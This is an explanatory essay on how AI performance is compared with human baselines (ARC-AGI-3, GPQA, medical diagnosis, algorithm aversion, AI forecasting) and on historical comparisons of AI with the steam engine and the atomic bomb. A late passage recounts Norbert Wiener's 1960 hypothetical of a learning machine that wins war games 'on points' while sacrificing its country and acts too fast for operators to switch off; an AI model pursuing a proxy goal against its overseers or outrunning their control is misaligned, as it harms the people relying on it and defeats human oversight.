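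The models may also have had more practice than the human participants, who had only the tutorial. Researchers at ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. They concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with short video games that come without instructions. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation tested 486 people in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. They earned $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they finished, and had to stop after 30 minutes on any one game. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

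The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games again reflects how it chose them. About ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that five or more typically did. If five out of ten people finish a game, a randomly chosen person has roughly a 50% chance of finishing it.

AI systems receive a different kind of score, based on how few actions they need. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, divides it by the number the AI used, and squares the result. If the median is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first one in the median number of actions earns 1/15 of the available score, or 6.7%. The best model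 at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it seldom got past the opening levels.

People who failed a level don't affect its baseline, which makes the standard higher than average human performance. But participants earned the same $5 however many actions they took, so they had little reason to use fewer. The method also doesn't penalise a model for reasoning before each move, for as long as its budget allows.

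In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set of 55 games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

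TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the difference between harnesses was larger than the effect of extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many news reports, including TNW's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

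The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other because they all get the same software, but there is a good case for using the Provider Adapter to compare a model with a person. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, and nobody asked the participants in San Francisco to rely on written notes. When a model loses its train of thought between turns, that looks more like an auxiliary factor than an inability to learn a game.

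A harness can also account for part of a model's score, so the foundation originally planned to use none for official scores. It had found that a harness built by a team at Duke University around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a score of 99.9% means there were almost no games on which the harness did not help.

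ARC Prize says Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This must refer to the Provider Adapter, because a model that did so well could not score only 62.7%. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the result "effectively reaching human parity" in a statement that OpenAI published. By the foundation's measure, Astra did better than most of the people tested, but the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while a person who solved one cost around $20.

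### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They wanted questions that people could not answer by searching the web. Experts who had, or were studying for, a PhD in the relevant subject got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly educated people from other fields got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

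AI companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give an average of about 70% for experts on it and 85% to 88% for leading models. By these figures, the models lead non-experts by even more than they lead experts.

Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions partly because most non-experts had got them wrong. This removed most of the questions those non-experts could answer, so they scored about 22% on the subset, worse than guessing, even with half an hour on the web. A fair baseline for the subset requires new participants, and OpenAI later recruited new experts, who scored 70%. The original experts, whose answers had also helped decide which questions to keep, scored about 81%.

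Someone who expects scientists to answer every question in their own subject correctly would overestimate their score by 20 to 35 points. However, an expert's wrong answer to a GPQA question isn't always a failure of reasoning. The question may come from an area of the subject that the expert has never studied. Models have an advantage on such questions because their training covers every area of all three subjects. Some of the official answers may also be mistaken or disputed.

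### Doctors without their usual resources

Human baselines can also be unfairly low. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that an AI system had diagnosed difficult medical cases four times as accurately as a group of doctors. Harsha Nori and colleagues at the company had turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive cases. The doctor or AI system read a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests and then named a disease. One language model had the full report and provided only the information requested, while another judged the diagnosis.

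Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model play a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses and challenging them. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, it got 80% of the cases right, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting. A comparison group of 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with 5 to 20 years of experience, averaged 20%.

These doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or AI tools, or consult colleagues. Microsoft acknowledged that doctors normally have such help, and said it had withheld it to compare the AI with unaided human performance. The AI could not search the web either, but it had been trained on a vast amount of medical writing and no longer needed textbooks, whereas doctors rely on them to look up what they rarely need.

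The doctors were also generalists, and the journal publishes cases because they are unusual or hard. A generalist who suspected a rare disease would normally refer the patient to a specialist. None of the patients was healthy or had a minor complaint, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO would order unnecessary investigations for such people. The study is good evidence that the system can diagnose rare diseases from written records. Microsoft did not measure how doctors would do on the same cases with a library and a specialist to call, and the 20% score is little evidence of it.

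GPQA's non-experts could use the whole web but still didn't score well, because they lacked the training to use what they read. Doctors have that training, so they would probably gain more from looking things up.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the convention of counting a problem as solved once an AI working alone beats a human baseline. They want researchers to test people and AI working together, and cite a study in which such teams assessed medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either people or AI alone. They admit that recruiting people makes testing slower and more expensive. In Microsoft's case, testing doctors who were using MAI-DxO would have been closer to how a hospital might use it.

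### Missing and unrepresentative baselines

Most tests of language models have no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced such tests at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The reviewers answered yes 146 times and no 305 times when asked whether an article compared models with people. That makes 451 answers, slightly more than the number of articles, but the share with a comparison is just under a third using either total. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review excludes tests that companies released without publishing them at a conference, and the share could differ for those.

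Without a human baseline, readers who see a model score 70% have to guess how people would do. They may assume people would get a perfect score, as the claim about inflated standards predicts, though nothing in the tests requires that assumption. A company may also claim that its model is "above human average" without saying which humans it means, a practice McCaslin and colleagues criticise.

Where human baselines exist, they are often weak. Kevin Wei and colleagues examined 115 of them in 2025. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, write that such reviews found small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results reported without any indication of uncertainty. The uncertainty can be large. If five out of ten people finish a game, as often happened in ARC-AGI-3, the success rate among people in general could plausibly be from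 about 24% to 76%.

Romero and colleagues propose measuring difficulty against the population of the whole world. In their scheme, a question's level depends on the proportion of people who would answer it correctly. On a scale with base 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and one that one person in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. The formula is

level = −log₁₀(*p*),

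where *p* is that proportion. They adjust the base for different abilities so that levels in, say, reasoning and knowledge mean the same thing.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore start from existing results, including international school tests. They ask an LLM to estimate how everyone else would do, allowing for age, schooling, language and what people forget after leaving school. They checked the method by having the LLM predict a whole sample's results from one subgroup's, and report low errors for the best versions. That is encouraging, but it can't show whether the estimates hold for untested populations. LLMs can also misjudge people, as BehaviorBench found on other kinds of task.

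In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recommend testing more people. They divide intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and would test each in a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. These adults would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. The researchers would report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms on each faculty, rather than one average.

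Their sample would probably set a higher standard than the world population would, because many adults never finished secondary school. An employer testing whether an AI system can do office work should compare it with people who might apply for the job, while a claim about "humans" in general should take everyone into account. The rule about using the same tools also needs care, because Microsoft followed something like it when it barred the doctors from using textbooks.

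A standard based on measured human results can still be too high. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on even one of ten faculties shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people would fall below the median on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it can't exceed half. Burnell and colleagues reasonably use the rule to find weaknesses, but as a definition of human-level intelligence it would exclude most humans.

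### Where people score nearly 100%

People usually score well below 100% on hard tests. The average person solves between half and three-quarters of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, and experts miss about three in ten questions on GPQA Diamond. The doctors scored lower still, at 20%, but the conditions they worked under make their score hard to compare with the others.

People come close to perfect on tasks that depend on ordinary seeing and acting, such as the active-observation test and, to a lesser extent, the spatial reasoning test. A judge who expected nearly everyone to succeed on these would be roughly right. ARC-AGI-1 falls in between, since two able people found it easy but online workers did not.

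Averaging such results into a general estimate of human reasoning would be a mistake, because test designers often choose questions by how well people do on them. The same people would have scored differently under another rule for choosing questions. ARC Prize keeps games that some people can finish and looks for ones that machines fail. For GPQA Diamond, Rein and colleagues kept questions that most non-experts got wrong.

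The figures also don't show how far off anyone's expectations were. Chollet and his colleagues measured how the public scored on ARC-AGI-2, but did not first ask AI researchers to predict the result.

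## Do experts overrate human judgement and so underrate AI?

Psychologists were studying experts who preferred their own judgement to a formula long before AI existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison of this kind.

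Paul Meehl discussed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book. He called a prediction "clinical" if a person weighed the evidence in their head and "statistical" if a fixed rule combined it. After later readers corrected an error in one study, the rule did at least as well as the person in all of them. In a study from 1943, counsellors predicted new college students' grades after reading their test results and an eight-page form about their lives and interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

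William Grove later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. He counted one method as better only if the difference was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly even. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Training and experience made little or no difference to the professionals' accuracy. In most of the studies the professionals had all the formula's information and more, so the comparison favoured them.

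Crude formulas can be more accurate than people because people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he built an equation that imitated their judgements. Every equation was more accurate than its clinician, because it gave each part of the test the same weight every time, while the clinician's weighting varied. The improvement was small, but it has held up in 15 studies.

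These results are about combining facts, which people often had to supply. A 1941 study of electroshock therapy used a scale of 30 ratings, some of them psychiatrists' own impressions of a patient's character. Among patients who recovered fully, the scale was right in about 90% of cases and the psychiatrists in about 52%. The psychiatrists evidently noticed useful things but weighed them badly.

### Why professionals rejected the formulas

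Most professionals carried on as before. Grove and Meehl answered 17 of their objections. Some clinicians said that the studies did not apply to them personally. Grove and Meehl replied that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, no clinician should assume they are one of them without keeping a record. Others said that statistics are irrelevant to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl asked how a patient who wanted to know how many people survive an operation would feel if the doctor gave that answer.

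One objection interested Grove and Meehl more. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would overrule the formula, and clinicians said they often knew something equally decisive about a patient. Grove and Meehl replied that clinicians and the formula are right equally often when they agree, so if clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with it, they would beat it overall, and the studies show that they don't.

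This doesn't quite prove that clinicians are wrong to overrule the formula for a special reason. Grove and Meehl admit that many disagreements arise only because the clinician weighs the same facts inconsistently, and that those errors could hide a smaller number of cases in which the clinician had noticed a special fact that justified overruling the formula. They did not know of any study that separated the two kinds of disagreement.

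They also speculated about motives, including fear of unemployment, pride, attachment to theories and a general dislike of machines outperforming human minds. But they thought the biggest cause was poor scientific education. Many practitioners had never heard of the comparisons and assumed that a deep understanding of a patient must give better predictions than an equation.

This is the clearest case of experts rejecting a better method because they overrated human judgement, but it has limits as evidence about AI. Grove and Meehl were campaigning for formulas, and they inferred their opponents' motives without measuring them. The experts were also professionals defending their own work, whereas an AI researcher who doubts that a language model can reason has no such job to protect and often has a career that depends on the model succeeding.

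### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested one possible cause by experiment. They asked people to play an admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Participants could earn $1 for each of ten accurate predictions, and chose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would count. Before choosing, some watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither.

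The model was better than the participants but far from perfect. In the first of the five experiments, among people who saw both sets of predictions, the model missed a student's true rank by an average of 23 percentage points and the participants missed by 27. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though most had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not put people off their own predictions in the same way. In a different task, ranking US states by airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

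Participants who had seen no predictions had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5), so they did not start out overrating human judgement. Among those who had seen only the model's predictions, confidence in the model fell to 2.49, while confidence in themselves hardly changed. Their error was to judge the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to losing faith in a satnav after one bad route, even though nobody would stop trusting their own sense of direction after one such mistake.

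The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so vanity can't explain all of it. But people seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. The participants were mostly students and online workers. There is less experimental evidence about experts, but *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer errors.

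### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They showed 202 people a photograph of someone and asked for the person's weight. Participants then received advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound off, and could change their guess. The figure was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either as other people's estimate or as the output of an algorithm. They measured how far people moved:

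weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Scores ranged from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from people. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds would typically move to 152 after advice from an algorithm and to 149 after advice from people. People also gave more weight to an algorithm when they predicted how songs would do in the charts, and even when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive.

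Logg and colleagues asked researchers who study decisions to predict the result of the attraction experiment. These researchers expected people to prefer human advice. They underestimated the public's trust in algorithms, perhaps because they had read so much about algorithm aversion.

In the last experiment, 70 national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. Their experience may have made them overconfident rather than hostile to machines. People generally give too little weight to other people's advice as well, so an expert who ignores an algorithm might ignore a colleague just as readily.

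### Why the findings differ

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people an algorithm's mistakes, while Logg and colleagues gave people advice without showing them how the algorithm had performed. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who hadn't seen the model at work usually preferred it too. Logg and colleagues also found a weaker preference for algorithms when people had to choose between an algorithm and their own estimate, because people tend to trust themselves over any adviser.

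The subject of the advice also matters. People have relied on friends over software for recommendations of books and jokes, where there is no correct answer. In another study, people who imagined being patients were more likely to accept an operation if a doctor recommended it than if a computer did. In a 2024 preprint cited in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, Jennifer Logg and R. Schlund proposed that the conflict comes from comparing hypothetical judgements with real ones. That could explain the result with imagined patients, but not the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants had money at stake.

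Studies have found that doctors can trust language models too little or too much. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave two groups of doctors advice from ChatGPT, but inserted errors into half of the cases for one group. That group scored about 73%, against 85% for the other, although all the doctors had taken a course on using AI.

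The way a model words its answers can also affect how much people trust it. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that people thought language models' answers were more accurate than they were, and that longer explanations made people more confident without making that confidence more justified. A formula for predicting parole outcomes can't gain trust through its wording, which is one reason to be careful about applying Meehl's experience to chatbots.

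### Predicting AI from what people find hard

Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, economists at Harvard, have a different explanation for why people misjudge AI. They argue that people predict a machine's results the way they would predict a person's, which they call performance anthropomorphism. People can do this without thinking that the machine has feelings or a mind.

In their model, a person's chance of solving a problem rises with their ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90% and 10%. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem (10% against 1%), but only a little over twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 40%). So if a student you don't know fails a problem, you learn much more about their ability if the problem was easy. If they solve it, you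 learn more if it was hard, because the strong student is six times as likely to solve a hard problem but only slightly more likely to solve an easy one.

This is a sensible way to judge students. *Human Learning about AI Performance* tested whether people apply it to AI, using 414 questions from an international school mathematics test. Online participants got 67% of them right and ChatGPT got 82%, but how hard a question was for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT could answer it.

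Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's answers, and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right overall. But people overestimated ChatGPT on questions that people find easy and underestimated it on those that people find hard. As a result, their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while predictions about people explained 39% of the variation in people's results.

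People who watched ChatGPT answer a question also changed their expectations as the model predicts. Their expectations fell more when it failed at an easy question than at a hard one, and rose more when it succeeded at a hard question than at an easy one.

The experiment also measured what people expect of other people, which most of this debate leaves out. Participants overestimated how well a random person would do on the hardest mathematics questions and underestimated that person's performance on the easiest. They still expected ChatGPT to beat a random person at every level of difficulty, including the hardest questions, where they overrated people.

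Dreyfuss and Raux use their model to work out what a firm with such beliefs would do. An AI system might be better than an employee at drafting contracts but worse at filing them, in which case the best plan is to use it only for drafting. A manager who thinks in terms of general ability won't do this, because if she believes it drafts better than her employee, she will assume it also files better. In the model, firms therefore adopt AI too late and then use it too widely.

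The results come from one version of ChatGPT and one subject, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that AI performance is always unrelated to human difficulty. In 2025 they added a field experiment with a chatbot that gives advice to parents. People lost more trust in the chatbot after answers that seemed less like what a person would say, even though those answers were no more informative about its quality.

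### The forecasting record

Forecasts are a stricter test because they can be checked later. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sponsored a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score an AI would achieve by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with domain experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems did it in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred,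 and the experts assigned 24.6%. In 2026 the institute said benchmark results suggested that the median expert on a newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

These errors are large and in the same direction, but they come mostly from tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts about AI in everyday work have often been too early. Herbert Simon's 1957 predictions are the famous example. Another came in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that machines would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

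Hinton did not overrate human beings. If anything, he underrated what radiologists do, which includes advising other doctors, talking to patients and carrying out procedures. Treating a job as a single task makes it look easier to automate than it is.

Experts overrated AI again in a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR had 16 experienced programmers work on their own projects and decided at random when they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, while machine learning specialists predicted a 38% cut and economists 39%. The work took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. The experiment was small and used tools from early 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones, but the forecasts were about the tools tested.

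### What made the low forecasts low?

Overrating people probably didn't cause the forecasters' errors about MATH. They had to predict a machine's score, which they could do without any opinion about people. Human results were also available, because the researchers who released the problems had reported that a computer science doctoral student who wasn't fond of mathematics scored about 40% and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%.

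A better explanation is that the forecasters misjudged a trend. The best score on MATH was about 7% when the test came out, so reaching 12.7% in a year looked reasonable. Google then trained a much larger model on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common of many answers. Someone who extrapolated from recent progress would have missed these changes. Nathan Meikle's experiments on exponential growth bias also support this explanation.

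Superforecasters' caution probably contributed. They earn their reputation by assuming that dramatic change is rare, which is usually right. They forecast AI less accurately than the domain experts did, as one would expect if this habit hurt them in a fast-changing field. It is harder to see why they would overrate human reasoning more than AI researchers do.

Forecasts of human-level AI also depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers did not have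 a settled estimate for any one bias to distort.

An exaggerated view of people could still affect such dates, because these questions do compare machines with human workers. It could also affect them less directly if a forecaster thinks mathematics is a special human gift and so expects machines to learn it slowly. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters to predict human and machine scores, telling half of them the true human scores, and letting everyone revise. If the informed half then expected machines to catch up sooner than they first predicted, their view of people would have been part of the problem. We can't separate this from the other causes using the forecasts made so far.

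### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

In February 2026 the question of how highly to rate people became central to a dispute in *Nature*. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their claim that the conclusion is "straightforward" once one compares fairly and avoids anthropocentric bias.

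Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and then ask what evidence we accept for it. Johnson, who summarised the argument for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is the ability to read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning an Olympiad gold medal and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, together with competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is making revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that nobody should demand the third, because hardly any human meets it.

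This is Papert's complaint about superhuman standards, now with much better evidence of what machines can do. They accuse critics who retreat after every AI success of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism", in a passage quoted by *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a blog post that agrees with them. Like other complaints about moving the goalposts, this one is weaker against people who chose a demanding standard in advance.

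Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which reproduces part of the comment, reports a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time. Each judge chatted for about five minutes with a person and a program together and had to pick the person. But the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who used slang. Without that instruction, judges picked it as the person 36% of the time. The judges were looking for an ordinary person rather than a brilliant one, and the program did better when its replies showed less knowledge.

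The expert level has a deeper problem. Johnson says that Chen and colleagues weigh the evidence the same way we evaluate human general intelligence. This works well for people, because someone who wins a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly count the faces in a photograph. Dreyfuss and Raux showed that this kind of inference can fail for AI, and leading models in 2026 solved only a few of the 85 visual problems in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Chen and colleagues could rightly reply that blind people have general intelligence too. But their critics can answer that a list of difficult achievements doesn't establish a machine's generality, since its easier abilities have to be tested separately.

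Dan Hendrycks and colleagues applied a human standard and reached a different answer. In October 2025 they proposed that artificial general intelligence should match a well-educated adult in ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. They gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 did well at mathematics but scored nothing for storing new information over the long term. This standard doesn't exaggerate what people can do, because almost everyone can remember what they learned the day before. But it gives such everyday abilities as much weight as mathematics, which Chen and colleagues presumably would not do.

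A philosophical blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects to the question itself because Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The post accepts that AI can do many of the clever things people do and isn't limited to one kind of task. The difference matters because AGI has become the name of an industry goal. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A program could have general intelligence in the sense that ordinary people have it and, like them, fall far short of that definition.

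## Who has compared AI with the steam engine and the atomic bomb, and what can such a comparison show?

People were comparing computers with the Industrial Revolution before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In October 1946 Lord Mountbatten, a British admiral trained as a wireless specialist, spoke at a dinner of radio engineers in London, and the British Institution of Radio Engineers (1946) printed the speech in its journal. He described ENIAC, an American computer with 18,000 valves that could work out the path of a projectile in four seconds, a task that took a mathematician about ten days. He concluded that the world faced a new revolution, "not an industrial one, but a revolution of the mind".

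Mountbatten saw the Industrial Revolution as a warning because it had released new forces before people had learned to control them. He thought that only disaster could follow if this happened again. He mentioned Hiroshima but did not dwell on it, because he wanted to talk about scientists' other wartime work. Someone may have made the comparison with industry earlier.

### Wiener on the arm, the brain and the bomb

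The American mathematician Norbert Wiener mentioned both steam and the bomb within two pages of *Cybernetics*, his 1948 book about control and communication in animals and machines. He said the first industrial revolution devalued the human arm by making it compete with machinery. His example was that no labourer with a pick could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the modern revolution to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had, but the average person would have nothing left to sell that anyone would pay for. Geoffrey Hinton makes the same argument in his remark about ditch-digging machines.

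Wiener recalled that, long before Nagasaki, it had struck him that automatic control by computers was "another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil". He was ranking computers with the bomb in importance, without claiming that they would arrive as suddenly or kill as many people. He also worried about who would get the invention, since scientists could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He thought that suppressing it would leave it to the most irresponsible engineers, so he tried to warn trade union leaders instead.

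Wiener had a new science to promote, but he did not seek military customers. The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* describes his wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. After the atomic bomb, he announced in the *Atlantic Monthly* that he would no longer let "irresponsible militarists" use his work, according to Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener Channeling Norbert in the 21st Century*.

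Wiener returned to the industrial comparison several times. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he wrote that the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar labour. In a 1949 essay, he predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories acquired the new machines and went on valuing people as they did at the time. John Markoff quoted the essay in a New York Times article, which BeyondTHC reposted.

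Wiener's machines also descend partly from the steam engine. A review of *Cybernetics* in Time's *Science* section traced automatic control back to James Watt's governor of 1788, which let in less steam when an engine ran too fast. Within a few years the same section reported that many businessmen thought the "cybernetic revolution" was already in progress. This was premature. According to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

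The best-known modern version comes from *The Second Machine Age* (2014) by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT. They wrote that computers were doing for mental power what the steam engine and its descendants had done for muscle power. Wiener had used this comparison to predict that ordinary people would lose their place in the market. Brynjolfsson and McAfee used it mainly to predict much greater wealth, though they expected people to share it unequally. The comparison alone doesn't support either forecast.

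### Computers alongside the bomb

Computers and nuclear weapons share a history. After the war John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb, began building a computer in Princeton. According to the historian George Dyson, in *An Artificially Created Universe*, the computer's development and the race for the hydrogen bomb sped each other up. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) reported that *Pravda* had named atomic energy and computing machinery as the Soviet Union's top two research targets.

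However, a common origin doesn't make two inventions alike. The Second World War sped up both the development of the atomic bomb and the mass production of penicillin, but people don't usually treat that as a reason to compare them.

Dyson suggests a closer likeness between the computer and the bomb. In von Neumann's computer, a 10-bit instruction and a 10-bit address together fetched 40 bits from memory, which could contain further instructions. Dyson compares this doubling to the splitting of atoms in a bomb, where each neutron releases two more. But neutrons multiply because each one goes on to split another atom, while fetching 40 bits does not create another computer. Computers multiplied because components became cheap and people found uses for them. Von Neumann expected a few large machines to be enough.

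The critic Lewis Mumford grouped computers with the atomic bomb for political reasons. According to Hong, Mumford called the inventors of both "pyramid builders of our own age" in 1964. He thought centralised systems had always been weak because they depended on people who might disobey, and that automation was removing this weakness.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) later worried about a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. This danger doesn't depend on AI resembling the bomb.

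In the same article, Wiener used the Industrial Revolution to predict wages but thought it a poor guide to whether people could stay in control of machines. He thought people were complacent because they had formed their ideas about machines when machines "involved only power". A machine that also thinks and communicates might act too fast for its operators to understand what it is doing, and they might not know to turn it off until it was too late.

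### Size, speed, danger and policy

Recent speakers also use these comparisons to make different claims. In April 2024 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, used one to make a claim about size, telling shareholders that AI could be as transformational as the great inventions of the past several hundred years. A column in the Taipei Times quotes his list: "the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, computing and the Internet". Dimon was reporting to the owners of a bank that had spent heavily on AI, so he had a reason to make the spending sound wise. The column also quotes Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor. Scott called the steam engine the closest metaphor for what AI means for humanity.

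Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, compared speed as well as size. In August 2025 he told the *Guardian* that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster, and he repeated the figures at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Ten times as much change in a tenth of the time would mean a hundred times as much change per year. But Hassabis didn't say whether he was measuring income, scientific discoveries or something else, and the claim would mean something very different for each. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and no longer has a product to sell, made the more modest claim in 2025 that AI was "perhaps" comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

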